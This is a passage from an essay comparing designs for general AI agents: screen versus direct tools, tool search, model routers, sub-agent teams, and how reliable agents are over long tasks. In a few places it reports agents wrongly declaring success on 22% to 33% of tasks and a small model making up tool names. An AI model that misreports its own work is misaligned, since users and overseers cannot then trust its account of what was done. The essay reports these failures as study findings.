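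With the separate products of early 2025, the user had to transfer results from one product to the next. They would have read deep research's report, typed the hotels into a spreadsheet, told Operator which one to book and made the calendar entry themselves. If they forgot to copy a detail such as a cancellation deadline, the next product didn't have it. Operator also had no shortlist from which to pick another hotel if the first was full.

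But copying also made the user look at each result. If a merged agent mistakes a price per person for the price of the room, the error can pass from the notes to the spreadsheet and then to the booking form before anyone sees it.

### Screen control against direct tools

Often the agent could do the same step in more than one way. The main tools differ roughly as follows:

| Tool | Speed and cost | What it can reach | Typical failure |
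|---|---|---|---|
| Text browser | Fast and cheap | Pages made mostly of text | Misses prices, pictures and forms that need a full browser |
| Visual browser or whole screen | Slow, with an image to process at almost every step | Nearly anything a person can use | Does steps in the wrong order or can't find a control |
| Terminal | Fast | Files, data and programs that accept commands | Makes a file that looks right but breaks the program's conventions |
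| Connector or other direct tool | Fast, often one request per action | Only the services and actions that someone has built it for | Lacks the action, or the model picks the wrong tool or settings |

Screenshots use the most tokens. Each one takes up about 2,000, as Fan, Li and colleagues reported in *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026). Small controls can also be surprisingly hard to operate. The podcast's host mentioned date pickers, which matter for an agent that books trips. Direct tools avoid much repetitive clicking, but *HybridCUA* (2026) points out that they work only with the applications their developers designed them for.

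*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications. Every agent got the same instructions, starting files and grading. Some could use only the screen, mouse and keyboard. Others could use only a library of commands for each application, and could not write their own code to get around gaps in it.

| Model | Through the screen | Through commands |
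|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1%, 456 seconds per task | 24.3%, 254 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9%, 346 seconds | 24.3%, 249 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1%, 245 seconds | 25.2%, 209 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 48.2%, 188 seconds |
| GPT-5.5, after the researchers added missing commands | Not tested | 69.3% |

The three models that used both the screen and the command library were about twice as successful with the screen, though slower. Much of the problem was that the library's original commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the graders' checks. Adding the missing commands raised GPT-5.5's score to 69.3%, above the best screen agent. But the researchers used the graders to identify those commands, so this score is closer to an upper limit than to what a user would get.

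The library's gaps also made success rates vary much more across task categories when agents used commands. GPT-5.5 completed every game-development task through commands but only 9.8% of the graphics-debugging ones. GPT-5.4, using the screen, completed between 43% and 88% of tasks in every category. In a sample of 80 failures with each method, missing or faulty commands accounted for 94% of the command failures. Of the screen failures, 61% came from getting the sequence of operations wrong and 39% from not finding the right control.

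A real agent can usually write its own code, which makes the terminal much more useful. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) describes a test of two coding agents on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld whose tasks were meant for screen control. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 54.0% and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 49.9%. After an audit of the results, those scores rose to 71.8% and 68.5%. The same models scored about 78% when they worked through the screen. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% using the screen alone, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*.

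The gap between clicking and sending text requests can nearly disappear when both offer the same operations. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave Google's Gemini Flash models tasks such as finding a route through a building and marking objects in a video. The models used the same software either by clicking or by sending it text requests. Scores were within four points of each other on all four kinds of task, and clicking scored higher on two. However, the researchers had built the software themselves and included a control for every operation the agent needed, which most booking sites don't do.

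We can no longer assume that screen control usually fails, so the better reason to avoid it is that it takes longer and costs more. For the trip, this favours using a connector for the calendar, if one exists, and the visual browser for a small hotel that has only a website.

### How models use the choice

A general agent can combine these routes within one task. In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents three routes: code, the screen, and accessibility data, the information about buttons and fields that programs provide for screen readers. With accessibility data, the agent can tick a box by name without working out where it is on the screen.

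CUA Driver, an open-source interface, offers the same three routes as the new interface. On the original OSWorld, GPT-5.4 scored 65.6% at $2.52 per task with the new interface, against 62.3% at $5.65 with CUA Driver. The new interface lets the agent send several actions at once and reports what changed, so the agent doesn't have to look again after each action. The design of the tools therefore affected both score and cost, even when the agent had the same kinds of tool to choose from.

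The researchers then tested the agent with some routes removed. Without accessibility data, GPT-5.4's score fell by 2.8 points. Without screenshots and the mouse, the score did not clearly change, but the agent needed 12% more steps.

The models also chose very differently. Of the actions and observations that did not go through code, GPT-5.4 used accessibility data for 80% and Claude Opus 5.5 used the screen for 94%. Both did better than they had with CUA Driver. I would not treat either preference as the correct one, because each probably depends as much on the model's training as on the task.

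Mixing routes can leave the agent acting on an outdated screenshot, a problem that a single-tool product doesn't have. Suppose the agent takes a screenshot, presses a button through accessibility data, and then clicks at a position from that screenshot. If the button opened a dialog box, the click may land on something else. Wang and colleagues' interface checks the layout before each click and sends a new screenshot if the layout has changed.

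Smaller models often fail to use helpful tools. Fan and colleagues tested two versions of an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on OSWorld-MCP, a version of OSWorld with added direct tools. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting tools to models.) The added tools raised the reasoning version's success rate from 30.5% to 34.5% but lowered the non-reasoning version's from 25.4% to 19.5%. The non-reasoning version never used the spreadsheet tools and sometimes made up tool names.

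Even the reasoning version used a direct tool on only 24% of the tasks where one could have helped. It used none on the VLC media player tasks, although tools were available for 16 of the 17. When the researchers rewarded the model for calling tools, the share of spreadsheet tasks on which it did so rose from 3% to 33%, but its accuracy on new tasks did not improve.

### The cost of a large tool set

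A merged assistant may have connectors for email, calendars, storage, messaging and a company's own systems. The model needs a description of what each tool does and what information it requires. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) gives an example of five ordinary workplace services with 58 tools, whose descriptions took up about 55,000 tokens before the user had typed anything. Slack's 11 tools took about 21,000 tokens, nearly as many as GitHub's 35, so the number of tools is a poor guide to the length of their descriptions. Anthropic had seen descriptions take up 134,000 tokens in its own systems.

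More tools also mean more ways to choose wrongly. Anthropic found that the most common failures were picking the wrong tool and entering the wrong parameters, especially when tools had similar names, such as "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel". An agent that confused these two could send a private message to a whole team.

Anthropic addressed this with tool search, where the model starts with a single search tool that takes about 500 tokens. When the model needs to do something on GitHub, it searches for "github", and the harness loads the few tool descriptions that match. In Anthropic's example, this cut the context used before any work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. On internal tests with large tool libraries, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5.

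Opus 4.5 gained fewer points from tool search than Opus 4 because it made fewer errors to begin with. Tool search eliminated 42% of its errors, compared with 49% of Opus 4's, so the problem persisted in the newer model. The company was testing its own feature, but the direction of the results is plausible.

Claude's ability to pick the right tool gets much worse beyond roughly 30 to 50 tools, according to Anthropic's later guidance in *Tool search tool*. The five services above would already exceed that threshold. Separate products had less of this problem because each carried only the tools for its own job. Tool search is now on by default in the software that developers use to build agents on Claude, as Anthropic's *Tool search* explains.

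Searching for tools adds a step and can miss the right one. It matches words in tool names and descriptions, so the agent may never find a tool with a vague description like "Execute order query". Anthropic advises developers to keep the three to five most-used tools loaded all the time. Finding a tool also doesn't ensure that the model will use it. Fan and colleagues' harness narrowed 120 tools down to 18 at each step, and their models still left most of them unused.

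Tool results fill the context too. Anthropic gives the example of checking which of 20 employees went over their travel budget. Fetching each person's expenses separately would put more than 2,000 receipts and other items into the model's context. The model can instead write a short program that calls the tools, adds up the expenses and returns only the names. On complex research tasks, this approach reduced average token use by 37%. The trip agent could compare forty hotels this way, but it would not notice anything odd in the results its program discarded.

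To save tokens, Fan and colleagues dropped the screenshot after a successful tool call and kept two older screenshots instead of four. This cut input tokens by about a third but lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. Training the model under the same rule removed the loss. Relying on the tool's own report is still risky, because a find-and-replace command can return "success" after replacing nothing, and the dropped screenshot would have shown that the text hadn't changed.

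### GPT-5's router

The agent also has to decide how much to reason. A tight flight connection may need extra thought, but a question about the local currency does not.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router, a component that decides which model, mode or amount of reasoning a request gets. This router sent each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI said the choice depended on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". The company kept training the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. The first two are only indirect evidence that an answer was right, because people may well prefer a quick, confident answer to a slow, correct one.

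When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed its older models from users' accounts, and existing GPT-4o chats opened in GPT-5, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025). After complaints, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back, and by 12 August it was in the model menu again for all paying users. OpenAI later scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026).

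Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, linked users' anger to the router. But the first thing OpenAI restored was an old model that people liked. Because OpenAI introduced the router and forced the upgrade at the same time, it is hard to tell from the complaints how often the router chose badly.

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically routing questions for free users and subscribers to its low-priced Go plan. Their questions went to the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router, according to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025).

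OpenAI's stated reason for the change was "to maximise choice", according to a release note quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes it to cost-cutting in its headline. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* puts more weight on impatience, since reasoning models are slow and people expect software to be fast.

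Cost and user impatience seem more convincing explanations for OpenAI's return to manual choice for free users than a wish to give them more choice. In four months, the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, and the number of daily ChatGPT users had suffered. Because so few free users had chosen reasoning models before the router, returning to manual choice meant that most would get the fast model. The router may have been choosing well for answer quality, but it was still a bad feature for OpenAI if people left before the better answer arrived.

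### Models that set their own effort

A router has to choose the tools and reasoning effort before the work starts. "Find me a hotel in Lisbon" might take ten seconds, or half an hour if there is a football final that weekend. A reasoning model can adjust after each result by thinking more, calling another tool or giving its answer.

Training can teach the model when to stop by rewarding efficiency, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent. One simple way to do this is to charge for each token:

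$$R = r - \lambda n$$

Here $R$ is the total reward, $r$ is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, $n$ is the number of tokens the model used, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. If $\lambda$ is 0.00001, another 10,000 tokens of reasoning reduce the reward by 0.1, so they are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. A higher $\lambda$ produces a model that uses fewer tokens but also gives up sooner on hard problems.

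Developers often keep an effort setting on top of this, with levels such as low and high, but the labels are not comparable between companies. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 at low effort scored 71.6% on the original OSWorld, higher than the 65.6% GPT-5.4 scored at extra-high effort.

Less reasoning can also mean worse use of tools. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the non-reasoning model wrongly declared success on 33% of tasks, compared with 22% for the reasoning model. The two models differ in other ways, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. Still, an agent trying to save time on a booking could skip checking whether it went through.

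### When the user no longer chooses

Until September 2026, Claude's users decided how big a job was. Anthropic's *Choosing between Claude Cowork or Chat* suggested Chat for people still working out what they wanted, and Cowork for people with a clear deliverable they could describe once and come back to. In the merged version, Claude decides whether a request needs a quick reply, a document or an hour of work.

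Vonk (2026), in *Cowork and chat become one Claude*, accepts that the old choice was a nuisance but objects to how Anthropic replaced it. The model that does the work also decides how much work to do, so it has "no independent view on whether it routed correctly". A separate router can also choose badly, but a company can test and correct it without retraining the model that does the work.

Users also lose a moment to think about how much they are asking for. Someone who wanted a rough idea of hotel prices may get a long research project, which takes time and can use up more of their subscription limits. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* states that Cowork uses up these limits faster than chat. By default Claude asks before each action, so the user can stop it, but they can turn this off for a whole conversation and forget they did.

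Some controls became harder to find or disappeared. Vonk notes that the web search switch is gone and that users have to start deep research from a menu or with a typed command. Accounts with the new version can't go back to separate modes. Incognito chats still open in the old version, where Claude can't create files or run code.

A hidden choice also makes a bad answer harder to interpret. If the assistant recommends a poor hotel, the user may not know whether it searched thoroughly and judged badly or barely searched at all. With separate products, users at least knew whether they had asked for deep research. Anthropic published no figures on how often people had picked the wrong mode, so it is hard to say how much the merger helped.

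For most people, an automatic choice is probably still better than a menu, given how few free ChatGPT users chose reasoning for themselves. But the user often knows something the model can't infer from the request, such as whether they are idly curious or about to spend £2,000. If the agent estimated how long the job would take and offered a button for a quick answer instead, users could apply that knowledge without learning the names of the modes.

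## One agent or a coordinator with specialist sub-agents

Users may also not know how many agents are working on their request. Claude's Research feature and OpenAI's deep research both look like one assistant, but Research starts several agents, while deep research began as a single agent, according to the Agentic AI Wiki.

A coordinator with specialist sub-agents resembles the separate products of early 2025, except that a model, rather than the user, now carries results from one to the next. The model can lose details in the process, as users did.

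### How the two designs work

One model can do the whole task in a single loop, with one context and access to every tool, as in the earlier example of booking a trip.

The other design has a coordinator, which splits the task and hands out the parts. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes one that works roughly like this:

1. The coordinator analyses the request and saves a plan to a separate memory, because the harness cuts its context if it exceeds 200,000 tokens.
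2. It starts sub-agents, typically three to five at once. Each gets an objective, a format for its report, advice on tools and sources, and limits on its task.
3. Each sub-agent searches in its own context, judges the results and searches again if necessary.
4. The coordinator combines the reports, and either starts more sub-agents or stops.
5. A separate agent matches the claims in the finished report to their sources.

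Parallel work cut research time by up to 90% on complex requests, but early versions of the system started 50 sub-agents for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. In *Anthropic*, a blog post, Willison (2025) wrote that he had been sceptical about multi-agent systems until he read Anthropic's account.

### What hand-overs lose

Suppose a coordinator plans the trip to Lisbon. At each hand-over, the sender has to guess which details the receiver will need:

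| Hand-over | What the sender has read | What it passes on | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator to hotel sub-agent | The whole conversation with the user | "Find three central hotels under £150 a night" | The user can't manage stairs |
| Hotel sub-agent to coordinator | Forty pages of prices, photos and reviews | Three names, prices and ratings | Recent guests complained about building work next door |
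| Coordinator to booking sub-agent | The shortlist and the user's plans | A hotel and dates | The user may have to cancel |

A sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000, according to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, an outside summary of the company's advice. If it reads 40,000 tokens and returns 1,500, about 96% of the material never reaches the coordinator. Most of the omitted material is presumably worthless, and keeping it from the coordinator is much of the reason to have sub-agents. *What Does Information Theory Say About Designing Agentic Systems?* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in deep research products and Claude Code, where smaller models summarise material for a larger one.

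The sub-agent decides what to leave out without seeing the whole task. The coordinator can request more detail, but it will not do so for building work that the sub-agent left out of its report. A single agent also loses material when its context fills up, but it reads the reviews with access to the user's full request.

### The case for sub-agents

Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4 working alone with a team in which Opus 4 coordinated sub-agents running on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The team scored 90.2% higher on Anthropic's internal research test. One request was to identify every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The coordinator divided this into smaller tasks, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

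The team also used much more computing. Anthropic's agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many, nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that sub-agents work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens".

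The 90.2% is therefore a poor measure of teamwork itself, but the gain is still real. A single agent can't always make good use of four times as many tokens, because its context eventually fills up, while each sub-agent starts with a fresh one. Paying for more contexts may be sensible when a request is valuable to a company and can be split cleanly.

Anthropic considered the coordinator and sub-agent design a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, including most coding.

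### The case for one loop

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued the other side in the same month. Its co-founder Walden Yan proposed two principles in "Don't Build Multi-Agents". *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes the first as "Share context, and share full agent traces, not just individual messages". A trace is the record of everything an agent read and did. The second principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

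Yan compared splitting a task to a game of telephone in the interview *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), which uses a clone of the mobile game Flappy Bird as its example. If one sub-agent draws the scenery and another draws the bird, each has to choose a visual style, and the two may clash even though both sub-agents followed their instructions. A better summary at the end would not help much, because someone would still have to redo one of the pieces.

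This objection is stronger for building things than for looking things up, and a merged assistant does both. Two sub-agents that edit the same spreadsheet can easily interfere with each other, while two that read about different companies rarely do.

Cognition partly changed its mind ten months later, in April 2026. It reported that a narrower class of multi-agent system now worked, in which several agents contribute ideas but ["writes stay single-threaded"](Cognition).

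Many agents can read and advise, but only one changes the work. In Devin, for example, one agent reviews code that another has written. The reviewer catches an average of two bugs in each proposed change, and 58% of those bugs are severe, according to ZenML's *multi agent systems in production code generation and review at scale*.

Devin can also hand parts of a large job to other Devins, each on its own virtual machine. These agents write in parallel, but not to the same files at the same moment, so conflicts come up when someone combines their work. Cognition still found it hard to train models to delegate and to communicate with one another. Its two positions are more similar than they seem, because a reviewer that reads finished code already has most of the information it needs.

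### A comparison with equal budgets

Anthropic and Cognition were both describing their own products. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a more controlled comparison, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave every design the same tools, the same prompts and a matched budget for reasoning. The five designs were:

- **Single:** one agent works in one loop.
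- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and the system joins their answers without checking them.
- **Centralised:** a coordinator directs three sub-agents for up to five rounds.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate for three rounds and look for a consensus.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator directs sub-agents that can also message one another.

The table gives the single agent's average score and how much two of the other designs changed it. The changes are relative, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

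| Tasks | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks such as email and calendars) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
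| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The average change across all tasks and team designs was −0.3%, but results varied widely.

The financial questions were easy to divide among sub-agents. One could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. In PlanCraft, by contrast, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite into place and crafting it. When the coordinator gave the recipe to one sub-agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, the team used its budget on messages.

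The web research result raises doubts about Anthropic's account, because with equal budgets a coordinator gained almost nothing on the kind of work where Anthropic had reported a 90.2% gain. But the budgets were small, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, and a product like Claude's Research reads far more than that. Although the experiment is a fair test of whether dividing the work helps by itself, it is a weak test of whether sub-agents help once a task no longer fits in one context window.

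*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compared one agent with five team designs on questions that require several linked facts, using three families of models. With equal thinking tokens, the single agent matched or beat the teams unless its ability to use its context had deteriorated enough. Sub-agents seem to help mainly by providing extra contexts, which only large tasks need.

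### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also proposed a rule for choosing a design, which is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The rule comes from two terms in a regression fitted to 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. Together they estimate the effect of adding agents as

$$(0.040 - 0.236\,P)\,N$$

where $P$ is the single agent's score and $N$ increases with the number of agents. Both are in standard units, so 0 means average. The effect is positive when $P$ is low and reaches zero at $P = 0.040/0.236 \approx 0.17$, which corresponds to a score of about 45%.

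This makes intuitive sense because a strong agent leaves fewer mistakes for a team to fix, while the team still has the overhead of exchanging messages. When tested on software repair and command-line tasks, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 cases.

The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%. The 0.236 also lost statistical significance when the researchers accounted for similarity among results on the same benchmark. The term that remained significant was the single agent's score by itself, although the researchers call this saturation effect their most robust finding. That term mostly shows that teams do better on tasks that a single agent also finds easier, which would be true even if extra agents never reduced performance.

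The full regression correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the combinations held out from fitting. It did worse on three newer models, where it predicted that the hybrid design would win every time, but the centralised or decentralised design won instead. A company would do better to test both designs on its own tasks than to rely on the regression.

### How errors spread between agents

The study reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for centralised teams. These factors are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, and they don't measure how many more answers are wrong. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on about 53%, so independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as often. In the regression, error amplification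 did not significantly predict performance by itself.

Single agents left out something they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases. Centralised teams did so in 8.3%, because the coordinator could compare the sub-agents' reports and notice gaps, and they also contradicted themselves less. Hand-overs lose information, but they also let another agent check the work. Independent teams had the extra agents without this check, and their omission rate stayed at 24.1%.

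More communication was not always better. The hybrid teams had coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams. They also took 44.3 turns on average, compared with 27.7 for centralised teams and 7.2 for a single agent.

A coordinator can catch a sub-agent's error only if it sees some evidence of it. For example, it may notice that a sub-agent has reported a hotel's price per person as the price of the room if another source gives double the figure. But when all the sub-agents read the same misleading page, their agreement is little evidence that they are right. Similarly, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that copies of one model with different role names may search more widely but do not automatically provide independent evidence. The review finds separate agents easiest to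 justify when there are real differences between them, such as in their models, expertise or permissions. Separate permissions can also serve as a security barrier.

### Stronger models and sub-agents

If sub-agents mostly make up for a model's weaknesses, better models should need them less. The three newer models that Kim and colleagues tried on web research give a mixed answer:

| Model | Single agent | Best team | Relative gain |
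|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 41.2% |

All three models had the same score on a general index of ability. Their teams scored nearly the same, and the gain depended on how well each model did this task alone. GPT-5.2's three extra points could be due to chance on a test of 100 questions.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes a more direct test on business software, comparing one agent with a pair in which a planner directs an executor. Both setups used the same model and tools. The pair helped weaker models modestly, but the benefit shrank as the models improved, and the single agent was consistently more cost-efficient. On ERPNext, a program for running a company's accounts and stock, the pair did better on 24 tasks, 13 of them from the hard category, where several steps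 depend on one another. Planning help may therefore remain useful on the most difficult jobs for some time.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested the 45% rule in a new setting, where the agents work with a user. It detected no link between a model's ability and the gain from using a team, but the results were too uncertain to rule out a steep decline in that gain as models improve. The gain probably does shrink for tasks that fit in one context, but people also give better models larger tasks, which may not fit.

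Large teams of agents can be inefficient. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building an application used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. With more agents, both token use per agent and total token use increased.

### Teams on unfamiliar work

The designer of a multi-agent system has to choose its specialists in advance, but a general assistant receives requests that nobody planned for. OWL, a system with separate agents for browsing, searching and planning, scored 58.18% on GAIA's practice questions. It fully completed only 4% of the office tasks in The Agent Company, compared with 33.14% for OpenHands-Versa, a single agent. Soni and colleagues concluded that multi-agent systems that do well on GAIA fail to generalise.

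One team is limited evidence for that conclusion, especially because OWL ran on GPT-4o and o3-mini while OpenHands-Versa ran on the newer Claude Sonnet 4. An early version of the plain OpenHands agent, which ran on GPT-4o, is a closer match for OWL. It scored 8.6% and still outscored OWL, but by under 5 points instead of 29.

OWL also had no command line and could not edit existing files, but it had special tools for Wikipedia and archived web pages, which suit GAIA's questions. A single agent with the same tools would have struggled with office work too, so the result is better evidence against tailoring a system to one benchmark than against using sub-agents.

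### Small specialised models

Sub-agents can run on different models from the coordinator. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from NVIDIA researchers, argues that most sub-agents should run on small models. It defines a small model as one that fits on an ordinary consumer device and answers fast enough for one user, which in 2025 meant most models under 10 billion weights.

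The argument is that much of an agent's work is narrow and repetitive, such as filling in a tool request in a fixed format, and doesn't require broad conversational ability. Serving a 7-billion-weight model costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. Developers can also retrain the smaller model for a new task in a few GPU-hours, using examples from the agent's own logs. The researchers would still use a large model for open-ended conversation or general reasoning, but sparingly.

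NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the paper's argument. The paper cites the company's own small models, Nemotron-H and Hymba, as evidence, and its software for running models as a reason small models are practical. However, the paper says its views are the authors' own, and NVIDIA would also profit from the use of large models because it sells the chips that run them. A more serious weakness is that several of the comparisons set new small models against older large ones. The paper acknowledges the objection that a large model of the same generation will understand language better and may therefore do better even at narrow tasks.

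Kim and colleagues' results support that objection. When GPT-5 coordinated sub-agents running on the much smaller GPT-5 nano, the team answered 19% of the web research questions, 15 points below a team made up entirely of GPT-5. Across seven mixed teams with a coordinator, the average loss was 12.6 points. In the three pairs where the researchers swapped the roles, the team did slightly better when the stronger model did the searching, whereas research products usually have it coordinate. This result is consistent with information being lost in hand-overs, since even a strong coordinator can't recover a fact that a weak sub-agent overlooked.

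But those small models were generalists, and the NVIDIA researchers recommend training them for the job. Two companies report success with this. Chroma, which makes search software, trained a 20-billion-weight model on more than 8,000 search tasks and says the model finds documents about as well as the leading models, at up to 10 times the speed. Cognition trained a small model to detect bugs and says the model matches Claude Opus 4.6 on internal tests while running about 10 times faster. Both companies tested their own models on the task they had trained them for, where a specialist should perform best.

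A team of agents still needs a capable coordinator. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a team built on an 8-billion-parameter model matched a single 32-billion-parameter agent's score of 23% on the GAIA benchmark, but only when the coordinator reasoned before delegating. Without that reasoning, replacing one small agent with a team gave mixed results.

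Chroma's model also avoids part of the hand-over problem. It returns a ranked set of documents instead of a written answer, so the model that writes the answer can read the originals. For the Lisbon trip, that second model would receive the hotel's reviews along with its rating, and might notice the building work.

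## How reliable one agent is across a whole task

A merged agent avoids the hand-overs that a user or a coordinating model would otherwise make. The simple arithmetic below uses illustrative success rates to give an idea of how much this helps.

If booking the trip to Lisbon takes forty steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and any failure ruins the booking, the chance of success is $0.99^{40}$, or about 67%. Separate products might do every step equally well, but the user would have to move results between them twice. If each transfer succeeds 95% of the time, the chance falls to $0.99^{40} \times 0.95^2$, or about 60%.

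The merged agent may be slightly worse than a specialist at each step, since it has more tools to choose from. It still comes out ahead if

$$p > q\,h^{m/n}$$

where $p$ is its success rate per step, $q$ is the specialists' rate, $h$ is the success rate of a hand-over, $m$ is the number of hand-overs and $n$ is the number of steps. In the example, $p$ has to be above about 98.75%. The merged agent can therefore fail at 1.25% of its steps, against the specialists' 1%, before the advantage disappears.

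| Steps in the task | Specialists with two hand-overs | Success per step that a merged agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 98.0% |
| 40 | 60% | 98.75% |
| 200 | 12% | 98.95% |

In a long task, a small difference in reliability at each step soon outweighs the reliability lost in two hand-overs. By this arithmetic, merging helps most with jobs that switch often between kinds of work, and least with long jobs that are nearly all of one kind.

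### Repeated errors and repaired errors

The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that nobody fixes a failure. Neither is true of real agents.

An agent that mistakes a price per person for the price of the room will probably do so at every hotel. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found a similar pattern across whole tasks when it ran GPT-5 repeatedly on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If every attempt had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded six times in a row on fewer than 2% of the tasks. Trying again therefore helps less than it would if attempts were independent, because many failures will happen again.

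Agents do repair some errors, mostly ones they can see. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) injected faults such as failed logins and broken tool calls, with a probability of 20%. Most models lost little accuracy. A failed tool call usually returns an error message, which signals the agent to try again or find another route. If an agent repaired half of its errors, its chance of completing the forty steps would rise from 67% to 82%.

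A wrong price in a spreadsheet produces no error message. Fan and colleagues' reasoning model wrongly reported success on 22% of its tasks, so an agent's own final check can also miss a failure.

Users can also repair errors at hand-overs. Suppose the two hand-overs come about a third and two thirds of the way through the forty steps, and the user fixes half of the errors made before the second hand-over. The separate products would then succeed about 69% of the time, slightly more often than a merged agent that also gets 99% of its steps right. The benefit of removing hand-overs therefore depends partly on how carefully people read what they copy.

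### Average success and consistency

Most agent benchmarks report average success. This can't distinguish an agent that always solves the same half of its tasks from one that solves any task half the time. Two other measures can:

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks, $p_t$ is the agent's chance of success on task $t$, and $k$ is the number of attempts at each task. Pass^k is the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed, averaged over the tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one does. Three imaginary agents with the same average show how far apart the two can be:

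| Agent | Average success | Pass^5 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same half of its tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Has an even chance on every task | 50% | 3% | 97% |
| Always solves a third, never solves a third, has an even chance on the rest | 50% | 34% | 66% |

Pass@k is the right measure for a programmer who can test five attempts and keep the best one, but pass^k is better for an agent that reconciles the accounts every month, because every month has to be right. Pass^k also suits a booking agent, which usually gets only one chance to spend each customer's money correctly.

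### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues, all at Princeton University, argue that average success hides most of what engineers in aviation or nuclear power mean by reliability. They propose twelve measures in four groups:

| Quality | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
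| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change or someone rephrases the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it is right, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are |

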